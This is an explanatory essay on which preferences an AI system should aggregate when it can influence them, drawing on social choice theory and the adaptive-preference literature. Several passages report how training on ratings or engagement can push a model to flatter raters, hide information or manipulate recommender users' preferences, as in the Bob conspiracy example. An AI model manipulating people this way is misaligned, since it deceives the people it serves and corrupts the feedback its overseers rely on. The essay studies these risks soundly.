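# Which preferences should an AI system aggregate when it can change what people want?

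## How an AI system can influence the preferences it aggregates

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into a single ranking, choice or training target. Elections do this with ballots, and some AI systems do it with ratings, clicks or written opinions. For example, developers train chatbots on the judgements of many raters, and online platforms order their content by what users click and watch. These systems can also change the preferences they later count, because chatbots talk to people and platforms select what people see.

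When an AI system can change what people want, a high approval rate doesn't show whether the system gave people what they already wanted or people came to want what it gave them. Philosophers and economists have long asked which preferences should count when laws, markets or upbringing shape them, and AI researchers now face a version of that question.

### Preferences and aggregation rules

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Preferences differ from beliefs about facts, because two people can agree that a bypass will cut traffic by a tenth and still disagree about whether to build it. They also differ from feelings of satisfaction, because a person can get the outcome she ranked highest and feel little satisfaction.

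In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow defined the ranking precisely. He assumed that, given any two alternatives, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He also assumed that if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z. The alternatives are whole states of society, and she may order them by any standard, including her views about equality.

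An aggregation rule takes one such ordering from each person and produces a single ordering or choice for the group. Majority voting is the familiar example, but it can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arrow argued that with three or more options, no rule meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions for every set of orderings that people might hold.

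Arrow's problem starts from "a set of known individual tastes", and none of his conditions concerns how people acquired those tastes. One condition, which he linked to "citizens' sovereignty", requires that the group be able to reach any choice if its members want it. A rule can meet this condition even while the person operating it tries to change what the members want, because the condition covers only the step from preferences to choice.

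Economists had reasons for not studying how preferences form. Milton Friedman, in a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, called this a division of labour in which psychologists study how wants form and economists trace what follows from any given set of wants. Albert and Hahnel object that comparing the welfare effects of two economic systems depends largely on knowing how preferences form. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, also saw a moral appeal in taking preferences as they are, since a policy maker who does so can claim neutrality among different ideas of the good life. Both reasons weaken when the policy under discussion helps to form the preferences. A policy maker who appears neutral is then partly consulting the effects of her own earlier decisions.

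AI developers mostly adopted the economists' simplifying assumption that preferences are fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that existing methods for making AI systems act on human preferences model those preferences with a single fixed reward function, a formula that scores each outcome.

### Systems that aggregate preferences and reach the people who hold them

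To train a chatbot, developers commonly show human raters several answers to the same question and ask which is best. They fit a reward model, a program that predicts the ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. When raters disagree, developers have to combine their conflicting judgements into one training target. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem for social choice theory, the study of aggregation rules. The language model can influence raters during training, because they read an answer before judging it. Carroll and colleagues argue that training may therefore push the model to flatter raters, sound authoritative or hide information, if this gets them to pick its answers. After release, the model can also influence users through conversation, and developers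 may collect those users' ratings to train the next version.

A recommender system selects the videos, posts or articles that a user sees, often by predicting what the user will click. Some developers train these systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to a high total reward, with clicks or other engagement as the reward. One model learns from the behaviour of many users. Each click records what a user wants at that moment, which the system's earlier recommendations may have influenced. If some sequence of recommendations makes users easier to please later, training can teach the system to use it even if nobody looked for it.

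An AI drafting tool collects the written views of a group's members and proposes a statement or policy that many of them could accept, perhaps revising it after they vote or comment. The drafts that members read present some views as common ground, leave others out, and supply arguments and wording that may be new to them. This influence matters most when people have no settled view at the start. Bachmann and colleagues expect that to be common in public decisions about AI, where few of the affected people are experts, and they recommend deliberation while preferences are still forming. A tool that writes the drafts for such a deliberation helps form the preferences it later aggregates.

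To tell whether any of these systems influenced people, we need a baseline for what would have happened without the system's action. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing as the baseline. They count a system as influencing people if people's evaluations develop differently than they would have under that policy. An objective contains an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences people in this sense.

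In the paper's example, a recommender can show conspiracy material to a user called Bob. He dislikes it at first and scores the first item at minus 100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further item at plus 100. The total is zero after two items and 100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations over three or more steps will therefore always show him the material, even though he didn't want it at the start. The example shows that an ordinary objective, adding up a person's evaluations at each moment, is enough to give a system an incentive to change what that person wants. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how often real platforms have this incentive.

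### The circularity

Write P(x) for the preferences that people hold when policy x is in force, and F for the aggregation rule that maps preferences to a policy. A policy x is a self-confirming outcome if

F(P(x)) = x.

In words: adopt x, let people's preferences respond, apply the rule to the result, and the rule selects x.

If the policy does not affect preferences, P(x) is the same for every x. A rule that always picks one winner then has exactly one self-confirming policy, and it makes sense to ask what people want before anyone acts. If preferences are endogenous, meaning they depend partly on the policy, institution or system being judged, there may be several self-confirming policies or none.

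Sunstein found this structure in environmental law. According to a theorem by the economist Ronald Coase, if bargaining costs nothing, a factory and its neighbours will settle on the same level of pollution whichever side starts with the legal right. The theorem assumes that everyone's valuations are fixed, but Sunstein objected that people often value a right more because the law gave it to them, and less because the law gave it to someone else. Neighbours may value clean air more if they have a right to it, and less if the factory has a right to pollute, so each allocation tends to produce valuations that support it. He concluded that officials sometimes cannot simply find out people's preferences and satisfy them, because the law has already influenced those preferences and nobody can identify the ones that would exist without law. An AI system is an easier case in one way, because people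 can imagine a particular system being switched off, whereas some legal allocation of rights is unavoidable.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, an AI system chooses between policies A and B by majority rule. With only two options, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, so any problem in this example is separate from Arrow's. Forty people favour A and forty favour B regardless of the decision, while the preferences of the other twenty depend on it.

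| | Once A is in force | Once B is in force | Self-confirming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: the twenty come round to the policy in force | 60 favour A, 40 favour B | 40 favour A, 60 favour B | Both A and B |
| Case two: the twenty turn against the policy in force | 40 favour A, 60 favour B | 60 favour A, 40 favour B | Neither |

In case one, 60 of the town's 100 people end up favouring whichever policy the system adopts. If the town tries to decide between A and B by counting the people who get the policy they favour, the count is 60 either way. A more careful survey would not break the tie. Greater agreement would not break it either, because if all 100 people came to favour the adopted policy, the count would be 100 under both A and B.

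Unequal numbers would break the tie, but they wouldn't by themselves show which policy is better. Suppose A would end up with 60 supporters and B with 75. B would win, but that could be because people discovered its merits by living with it or because it had a better publicity campaign. A system that picks policies by their eventual support also has a reason to favor whichever policy wins more people over. The town could look for information that rankings don't contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Choice Theory* attributes to the economist Amartya Sen the view that a planner who ranks policies by social welfare may use other evidence, such as measurements of welfare that allow comparison between people. Such evidence could give the town a reason to choose A or B that the count doesn't provide.

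Bob's situation is an example of case one involving a single person. He prefers to be left alone if the recommender leaves him alone, but prefers the conspiracies if it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call such situations normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by every evaluation the person could come to hold. They add that the influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. If the conspiracies were replaced with classical music and every number stayed the same, many readers would change their minds about whether Bob was wronged.

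When people's preferences don't settle the choice between A and B, accidents of history may. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI deployment in general. The same people with the same incentives can often settle into any of several self-reinforcing patterns, and the timing, scale or interface of a new system may tip them into one pattern rather than another. The argument is theoretical, but it fits case one well, where the town stays with whatever it tried first.

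In case two, 60 people favour whichever policy the system did not adopt. The policies tie again, since each would have 40 supporters if adopted. A system that polled the town and obeyed the majority would keep switching between A and B, which is the simplest instance of the repeated feedback in later models. A single person can be in this position too. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Hare and Hedden, in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, discuss theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do. Such theories make it hard to advise an individual, much as cases one and two make it hard to choose for a group.

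### What exactly has changed

An aggregator usually records only a vote, a click or a rating, and very different changes in a person can produce the same record. Suppose a resident opposes a new bus lane in March and supports it in June, after many conversations with an AI assistant.

Her beliefs may have changed. She has learned that the lane will shorten her journey, and she wanted a shorter journey all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* gives a similar case: a person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities may stop buying it if she loses that belief, even though she still prefers healthy teeth to bad ones. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that changes in information, prices and income explain much of what looks like preference change, including addiction and the effects of advertising.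 *Preferences* questions whether this account can cover every case, because formal models of belief-driven change work only under fairly strong constraints.

Her preferences may have changed. She now ranks a quiet street above a fast drive, and no new fact explains it.

The options she knows of may have changed. The assistant mentioned a lane that operates only at rush hour, and she would have supported that in March if she had heard of it. Adding or removing an option can change a group's decision even when nobody changes how they rank the others. Arrow gave an example with three voters and four candidates, where each voter's favourite gets 4 points, the next 3, then 2, then 1. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the other ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y is removed, x and z tie, even though every voter ranks y below x. Whoever decides which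 drafts a group sees can influence its decision in a similar way. Over a longer period, a narrow set of options may also change what people want. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people come to want something less because it is out of reach.

She may dislike the lane as much as ever but be less willing to say so, because she has gathered that her neighbours expect support. A voting procedure combines votes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and people's votes need not match their preferences. Ratings need not match them either. A rater who gives an answer a higher mark because they enjoy its flattery may still want the same things as before. Sunstein adds that people's choices as consumers can diverge from the judgements they express in politics, so their answers depend on the setting in which they are asked.

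Records of behaviour rarely show which of these changes occurred. Many psychology experiments seemed to show that people value an item more after choosing it. Chen and Risen argued in 2010 that the choices may instead have revealed preferences the participants already had, a criticism that *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* discusses. A recommender's logs have the same weakness. If a user watches more cooking videos each month, she may have acquired a taste for them, or the system may have detected a taste she already had.

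The distinction also limits what the formal results show. Carroll and colleagues define a person's "cognitive state" to include preferences, beliefs and emotions, so an influence incentive in their sense could be an incentive to change any of the three. Bob's conversion is arguably a change of belief. If he came to see that the conspiracies were false, his liking for the material might well disappear.

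### Four candidate answers

There are four main proposals for what the system should go by, and they treat the twenty movable people in case one differently.

- It could follow current preferences, what people want at the time of asking whatever caused them to want it, so that once the twenty have come round to A their support for A counts in full.
- It could follow reflective preferences, what people would want after good information and careful thought, and ask which policy the twenty would favour then.
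- It could follow uninfluenced preferences, what people would want if the system had not acted on them, and set aside any support that its own decision produced.
- It could apply a standard outside preferences, such as people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be something, and compare what A and B do for the residents' health or their part in political life.

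## Adaptive preferences in Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

The twenty movable residents of the hypothetical town change their minds because a policy is in force. A more familiar change of the same kind is when people stop wanting what they can't have. The social theorist Jon Elster tried to explain how this happens in an individual's mind. Amartya Sen argued that it makes satisfaction surveys misleading about poverty, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that it leaves some people with preferences that governments should not base policy on.

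### Elster's account of the fox

In the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes hanging too high to reach, says they are sour and leaves. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster used this story to criticize the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never get them. Elster concluded that this makes it difficult to justify keeping the grapes from him by appealing to his preferences.

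Elster called the process adaptive preference formation. A person finds it painful to want something she can't have, and the desire disappears because losing it relieves the pain. She doesn't choose this and usually doesn't notice it. Elster contrasted it with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want different things, as the Stoics recommended. A Stoic who gives up the desire for wealth knows what she is doing and why. In one of the epigraphs to Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm applies the contrast to the fable, writing that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes.

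Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who prefers the village after living in both a city and a village has learned something about each. She would probably keep that preference if a flat in the city became available. The fox would probably want the grapes again once somebody lowered the branch. So one way to tell adaptation from learning is to make the missing option available and see whether the preference lasts.

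Elster's category may still be too broad. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Hugh Breakey distinguishes five changes that can follow when someone faces an obstacle to getting what they want. Suppose a young woman wants to go to university and her family can't pay for it.

- She may come to believe that the desire is wrong, perhaps because her community teaches that women shouldn't study. She still has it, but she refuses to act on it.
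- She may become resigned. She still wants to go, but experience has taught her that nothing she does will help, or other people have taught her that her wishes don't count.
- She may stop wanting to go because the desire was making her unhappy, without changing her opinion of universities. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans.
- She may come to believe that degrees are worthless, although she has no new evidence about them. This is the fox's mistake.
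- She may get into the habit of feeling distaste whenever she thinks of university, while the original desire survives underneath and returns as soon as someone offers her a place.

She might answer "no" in all five cases to a survey question about whether she wanted to go to university. Only the third case clearly removes a preference without distorting a belief. In the first, second and fifth, she still has the desire but the survey doesn't record it, and in the fourth she has a mistaken belief about degrees.

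Breakey defends the third kind of change. Wanting what we can't get brings disappointment, anxiety and conflict with our other aims, so a person who drops such a desire may be acting sensibly. He also thinks Elster distinguished too sharply between planned and unplanned change. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells himself to grow up, is deliberately changing what he wants without following a Stoic training programme. If Breakey is right, people can adapt in many ordinary ways and still set their own ends.

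That still leaves Elster's complaint about using adapted preferences to choose a policy. Richard Holton's preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* divides the complaint into two parts. The first is that if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so a rule to satisfy preferences would give no guidance. The second is that satisfying an adapted preference doesn't seem good enough, because the fox would have done better with the grapes. The first part is a problem about circularity, and it arises even if every adapted preference is reasonable. In the notation used earlier, every policy x would be self-confirming if adaptation had no limit.

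### Sen's argument about deprivation

Sen wanted to know what happens when economists use satisfaction or the strength of desires to compare how well off people are. He was less interested in whether an adapted preference was irrational or unconscious. His argument, which he developed in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) and *Development as Freedom* (1999), has four steps.

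1. People who live with deprivation for a long time tend to adjust their desires to what seems feasible, partly because constant frustration would make life unbearable.
2. A measure of satisfaction or desire fulfilment compares what a person gets with what she wants.
3. If her wants have shrunk to fit her circumstances, she can therefore get a high score while she is still hungry or ill.
4. A policy maker who relies on the score will underestimate deprivation, and will underestimate it most among the people who have adjusted most.

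Sen wrote that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get", as quoted in Ingrid Robeyns's *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. A person who doesn't dare to desire better housing has a different preference or a weaker desire. A person who still ranks better housing first, but no longer feels pain at going without it, has changed only in her feelings. A survey of happiness would miss both people's deprivation, but a survey of how people rank their options could still detect the second person's.

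The four steps do not imply that the deprived person has made a mistake. In *On Ethics and Economics*, Sen described taking pleasure in small mercies as a way of surviving, and objected to policy makers who treat a loss as small because its victim has learned to bear it. The argument does need evidence from outside the score, such as the person's weight or illnesses, because without it an economist could not tell whether a person with modest wants is deprived or comfortable.

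Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, separated two claims that utilitarians often make together: that a thing matters only if somebody wants or enjoys it, and that it matters in proportion to how much they want or enjoy it. Someone could accept the first and reject the second. Adaptation causes problems for the second claim well before it does for the first, because it can weaken a desire without removing it. A woman who has almost given up hope of seeing a doctor may still want to see one a little. Her access to a doctor could still matter a great deal under the first claim, but the second implies that it matters very little.

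Sen and Williams noted a problem with the first claim. If a thing can be highly valuable when someone wants it only slightly, it has to lose all its value the moment that desire disappears. They preferred to say that a thing can be valuable even if nobody wants it. A person living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to imagine it. It would be strange to conclude that the regime takes less from her than from a braver neighbour.

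### The Singur health survey

Sen's best-known evidence comes from *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949), a survey of a rural area near Calcutta carried out in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. According to Sen's figures from the survey, nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were healthier, since widows in India were commonly worse fed and got less medical care than men. He inferred that the widows had come to expect so little that they didn't regard their condition as poor.

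The comparison supports a narrower claim than people sometimes use it for. A health rating is a judgement about one's condition, not a preference, so a widow who called her health good might still have preferred seeing a doctor to not seeing one. She might also have known she was ill but not said so, because complaining to an official seemed pointless or improper. The two groups may have differed in other ways too. For example, if younger widowers usually remarried and widows usually could not, the remaining widowers would have been older. To measure how far the widows overrated their health, we would need medical examinations of the same people, comparing widows and widowers of the same age.

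Sen later made a similar comparison between Indian states in a 2002 article in the *British Medical Journal*. People in Kerala lived the longest in India and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, which had much worse schools and medical services, reported the least. This difference is harder to explain by a reluctance to complain in one particular interview, but it may have as much to do with information as with lowered desires. People who see doctors and can read about disease are more likely to know when they have one.

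### Nussbaum and preferences that never formed

Nussbaum built her argument around women she had met in India. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Vasanti, from Ahmedabad, who stayed for years with a husband who drank, beat her and spent the household's money. Vasanti found the violence painful, but thought women had to put up with it. She eventually left him and earned her own living with the help of loans. Jayamma, from Trivandrum, spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no prospect of promotion. She didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were and would stay.

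Rosa Terlazzo's *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014) discusses another of Nussbaum's examples, in which women in Andhra Pradesh had no electricity, teachers or bus service. They didn't regard this as bad, because they had never known anything else.

These women differ from the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up. Elster's mechanism starts from that frustrated desire, but a woman who grew up without schools may never have wanted to attend one. Upbringing, fear, lack of information and lifelong habit can all produce her indifference without the process Elster described, so his test of making the option available may fail for her. The fox will reach for the grapes if the branch is lowered, but a woman who has never thought of herself as a possible pupil may stay at home even if a school opens next door.

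Nussbaum also denied that adapting to limits is bad in itself. A child who wants to fly like a bird is better off for giving up the wish. On Terlazzo's reading, Nussbaum distinguishes that child from Jayamma by a theory of justice and of the central goods that people have a right to expect, under which workers have a claim to equal pay but no one has a claim to fly. Nussbaum's case against a preference therefore depends on what the preference is for as well as on its history. Nussbaum supplied the missing standard with a list of central capabilities.

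In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argued that anyone who defends universal norms must treat some of the things people want as more important than others. She went further and held that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. Many men have preferred that women have no property or political power, and many women have not wanted these things for themselves. A government that added up those preferences would have a reason to keep the arrangement that helped to form them. She accepted that her position goes against what some women want for their own lives, and called this the more controversial part.

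Nussbaum reduced the conflict by asking governments to guarantee opportunities, which people can decline. A woman with the right to vote, for example, can stay at home on election day. Terlazzo thinks this answers only half of the worry about respect. The woman remains free to act on her own convictions because the government doesn't force her to live by its list. But if officials regard her preferences as defective whenever they conflict with the list, the officials still fail to recognise those preferences as worth having. Terlazzo also complains that Nussbaum relied on persuasive examples and never stated exactly when a preference counts as adaptive. This matters because an official who mistakes a poor person's considered view for an adaptive preference will discount it.

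### How far deprived people's reports adapt

Sen's argument allows adaptation to come in degrees, and later evidence suggests that it usually does. Robeyns describes a study by Tania Burchardt (2009) that used data from the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in a single week. Burchardt found that young people's stated aspirations varied with their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. This is some of the better evidence for Nussbaum's worry, because the option was formally open to them.

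It can't show by itself what the teenagers wanted. A sixteen-year-old from a poor family may want very much to stay at school but leave because her parents need her wages. Serene Khader, whose work Robeyns also discusses, warns against treating such constraints as psychological. David Clark (2009) reviewed research in development studies and concluded that the evidence gave only limited support to the adaptation argument and was hard to interpret.

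Subramanian and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested Sen's suggestion with national surveys from India. If the most disadvantaged people failed to notice or report illness, they might appear as healthy as everyone else, or healthier. But people with no education reported more illness and worse general health than the most educated. This is evidence against adaptation strong enough to reverse the ranking of social groups. A weaker effect is still possible, because the true gap in health may have been larger than the reported one.

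*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi, 2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People became less satisfied with their lives when they fell into poverty, and their satisfaction showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. This is strong evidence against the idea that people soon get used to whatever happens to them. It is weaker evidence about Jayamma, because adults who become poor remember what they have lost, while she had never known better conditions at work. The study measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether people's rankings of outcomes changed.

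People may also be unable to adapt to some kinds of deprivation. Breakey points out that people with no control over their lives tend to become passive and unhappy, whereas Hellenistic adaptation would have left them content. He suggests that the deprivations people can't adapt to could help to identify basic human needs. If so, adaptation probably distorts preferences about some subjects more than others. People's requests may understate their need for schooling much more than their need for food, and anyone aggregating preferences who applied a single correction to "poor people's answers" would then get both wrong.

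### Baber's doubt about the standard cases

Harriet Baber, in *Adaptive Preference* (2007), argued that Nussbaum's women are making the best of bad options and don't prefer their deprived conditions. Vasanti preferred life with a violent husband only if she would have chosen it over a safe and independent life, and nothing in her story suggests that she would have. She left when she could. Jayamma's silence about her wages is what we would expect from a worker who wanted more money but knew that asking wouldn't get it. On this view, the women are badly off because they aren't getting what they would prefer if better options were available and they knew of them. A believer in preference satisfaction can accept that explanation.

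Baber added that some people in poor conditions do come to like those conditions, and that such people are usually better off if they get what they now want. Any objection to the conditions then has to rest on something other than the claim that these people's preferences are worthless.

Baber seems right about Vasanti, and probably about Jayamma. Putting up with something is different from preferring it, and Nussbaum's descriptions fit resignation at least as well as a change in preferences. The best reply is that Baber's defence relies on preferences over options that the women didn't have and in some cases had never considered. An aggregator rarely knows these preferences. A survey that asked the kiln workers what they wanted changed might have recorded no demand for equal pay, whether the women were content, resigned or unaware that anyone paid women equally. So Baber may successfully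 defend the theory that welfare consists in satisfied preferences without justifying the practice of inferring preferences from what people ask for.

On Nussbaum's account, if people preferred a better option all along, they should take it once it is safe, affordable and familiar. If many still decline it after they have had time to learn what it offers, either it isn't better for them or their preferences have changed in the way she feared. To decide which is true, we need a further argument about what is good for people.

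### Dorsey's doubt about adaptation

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey accepts that adaptive preferences exist but argues that adaptation doesn't explain why we should distrust any of them. The fox's preference is suspect because he holds a false belief about the grapes, which would be just as much of a problem if he had picked it up from a careless friend. If a woman declines an education out of fear, the fear is a reason for doubt whether or not schools are scarce. If we remove the false beliefs, the fear and the lack of reflection, we may be left with something like the child's decision to stop wanting to fly, which nobody thinks we should override.

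Breakey makes the same point with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game. Although her preference came from coercion, stopping her from playing would clearly harm her. Nussbaum also concedes much of Dorsey's point when she claims that we need a theory of central goods, since on her view adaptation alone doesn't tell us which preferences to discount.

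This is a strong objection to a rule that gives a preference less weight merely because the person adapted to her circumstances. But adaptation can be useful as evidence even if it isn't a defect. When people's wants closely follow what they already have, we have reason to check for false beliefs, fear and missing information, starting with those who have least.

The other question is what a preference can justify. Amy's love of tennis is a good reason to let her play now, but it doesn't show that her parents were right to force her. Similarly, the fox's indifference might be a reason not to push grapes on him today without being a reason to have put them out of reach. Breakey likewise accepts adapted preferences as authoritative for the person who has them, but urges caution about some of the roles they could play in politics. A designer assessing whether an AI system's past decisions were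 good faces the same problem Amy's parents would face if they cited her enjoyment in their defence.

### What equal weights do to unequal demands

An invented example illustrates the consequences for aggregation. Two villages, North and South, have the same population and the same need for medical care, which would cost 8 units of funding to meet in each village. An AI system has a budget of 10 units and divides it in proportion to the villages' requests, giving every unit requested the same weight. North's residents have had a clinic for years and ask for the full 8 units, while South's residents have never had one and ask for 2.

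The system gives 8 units to North and 2 to South. If both villages had asked for what they needed, each would have received 5. The formula is not biased against South, and every resident can truthfully say their village got what it asked for, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem.

Next year's division depends on how completely people adapt. If each village asks for what it received last time, the requests are again 8 and 2 and the division never changes. A starting division of 5 and 5, or of 2 and 8, would also persist. Every division of the budget leads to requests that match it, so this is a numerical example of Holton's case of unlimited adaptation.

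Suppose instead that each village's request falls halfway between what it received and what it needs. North asks for 8 again, but South now asks for 5. South's share rises to about 3.8 units, then about 4.6 the next year, and keeps approaching 5. Partial adaptation delays a fair division here but doesn't prevent it. So it matters that the German and Indian studies found people still registering hardship. But the recovery depends on South's residents keeping some idea of what they need. If they had never learned what a clinic could do for them, as in Nussbaum's example from Andhra Pradesh, nothing would raise their requests.

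The effect of adaptation also depends on how people are asked what they want. Adaptation may have made South's residents want medical care less strongly, even though they still prefer more of it to less. A vote on whether to build them a clinic would then give each of them full weight, while a system that added up the strength of their requests would give them less. Voting protects people less if they have come to rank the clinic lower, and not at all if nobody thinks to put the clinic on the ballot.

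The designer could correct the division by counting each unit South requests four times. That would turn its 2 into 8 and give each village 5 units. But choosing four as the multiplier requires knowing what South's residents need, and the designer can't learn that from their requests.

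## The case for following current preferences

A designer who counts each of South's requests four times overrules South's residents about how much medical care to ask for. Even people who agree with her about the clinic may object to her having the power to decide, and want the system to follow current preferences instead.

### Authority over one's own life

When a friend decides to change jobs or join a church, we normally respect her decision without checking where the wish came from. Parents, friends, advertisements and luck have influenced everyone's wishes, so if outside influence were enough to disqualify a preference, no preferences would count.

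In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2013) uses elections as his model of free choice. Polling officials count a vote without asking why the voter chose that candidate, and the secret ballot keeps others from pressuring her. He wants a similar "decision box" around people's other choices, and he sees privacy rules, fair legal procedure and property rights as ways to build it. In his view, people have freedom of choice when the causes of a choice make no difference to its legitimacy.

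A society can count every preference in full and still restrict how people try to change those preferences. In elections, many countries ban candidates from buying votes and keep campaigners away from the officials who count the ballots. An AI system that collects people's preferences while talking to them is doing the jobs of both the campaigner and the official. A defender of current preferences can therefore demand strict limits on what the system does to people before it asks them, and still insist that it count whatever they answer.

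The case for following current preferences also depends on who would overrule them. An official who discounts a preference because deprivation or propaganda produced it needs a theory about which causes distort people's wishes, and her theory may be wrong. The person whose preference she discounts has little chance of correcting her, since she can treat any protest as another product of the same influence. Companies also have their own interests to protect. If newspaper reports turned users against an AI company's product, engineers who were free to discount "influenced" preferences might discount those users' complaints first. A count of current preferences is easier to check, because anyone can ask the same people again.

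Averaging can also overrule people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a group of raters in which 60 per cent prefer direct answers and 40 per cent careful caveats. A model trained on their combined ratings will give everyone direct answers. Gârbacea argues that a model should instead learn each user's preferences, partly because this respects people's right to define their own values. Her proposal suits questions of style, where one user's answer needn't affect another's, but it can't settle where to put a clinic that the whole village has to share.

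Personal models have the same circularity problem. Gârbacea wants them to keep learning from users' ratings, corrections and engagement, so each new estimate of what a user wants may reflect the model's earlier influence on that user. She lists manipulation and value lock-in among the risks, and thinks developers can manage them by keeping some safety limits the same for everyone.

The appeal to authority is strongest when people are choosing for themselves. The men in Nussbaum's example, who preferred that women own no property, were also choosing for women. Their autonomy is no reason for a government to count that preference.

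### Bruckner's test

We can respect someone's authority without treating every passing wish as final. Bruckner argued in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that many preferences other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He used the person's own appraisal of her preference to tell the good ones from the bad ones, and he returned to this test in "Colburn on Covert Influences" (2011).

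Suppose a pianist injures her hand, takes up teaching because she can no longer perform, and comes to prefer it. She knows why she changed and is glad she did. Her preference adapted to her options, but on Bruckner's test there is nothing wrong with it, and an official would be mistaken to discount it. The test also doesn't require her to have full information about every career she might have had, a requirement Bruckner thought clearly too strong.

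The 2011 article concerns influences that are hidden from the person. Ben Colburn had argued that preferences formed by such influences are defective, and Bruckner replied that Colburn's argument doesn't establish this. One case they discuss is a person who learns what really caused her taste for ice cream and keeps the taste anyway. But Bruckner said that if he were rewriting his earlier defence, he would say more explicitly that people must reflect on how they acquired a preference as well as on what it is for.

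A listener who learns that a recommender gave her a taste for classical music may not mind and may keep listening, but a user who learns that a chatbot flattered her into supporting its maker's favourite policy may stop supporting it. Neither can reflect on the process unless someone tells her about it, so a company relying on Bruckner's test would need to disclose how its system had influenced people.

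Telling people how a system changed their preferences won't always be enough, because the system can also change how they judge that influence. Bob, the recommender user who became a conspiracy theorist, might learn exactly how it happened and be grateful to the system for showing him what he now believes is the truth. If his own reflection were the only test, his preference would pass it.

### Improvements that can't run in a circle

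Economists also worry that changing tastes make preferences an unreliable measure. Von Weizsäcker compares preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. He argues that such a rod could still be useful if we knew how its length changed, and he thinks we do know something about how tastes change. People tend to resist a change in what they consume, then get used to it and resist the next one.

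Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, made this precise. Write q(x) for the tastes that a person ends up with after consuming a basket of goods x for a long time. Her preferences are adaptive if the following holds for any two baskets x and y:

If she prefers x to y with tastes q(y), then she also prefers x to y with tastes q(x).

Under this definition, anyone who would switch to x while used to y will still prefer x once she is used to x. The definition also allows her to prefer whichever of the two she is used to. It doesn't require Elster's frustrated desire, and it includes people whose tastes never change as a special case.

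He then defined an improving path, a series of changes in consumption that the person judges by the tastes she has at each moment. She never ranks her present basket below the ones she has just left, and the last change takes her to a basket she ranks strictly higher. He also assumed that people would choose a series of improvements over staying where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change on the way. The 2013 paper has two main theorems about such improvements.

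- Theorem 1: if preferences are adaptive and also satisfy continuity, non-satiation and regularity, no sequence of improvements leads back to where it started.
- Theorem 2: if no sequence of improvements leads back to where it started, and if what a person eventually buys on a given budget doesn't depend on the tastes she began with, then her preferences are adaptive. There is also a fixed function V, with V(y) greater than V(x) when a sequence of improvements leads from x to y.

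Continuity means that small changes in a basket don't make its ranking jump, and non-satiation means that a person always wants more of something. Regularity is a further technical condition. The function V works like an ordinary utility function even though the person's tastes keep changing. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states that no improvement sequence is circular if and only if preferences are adaptive.

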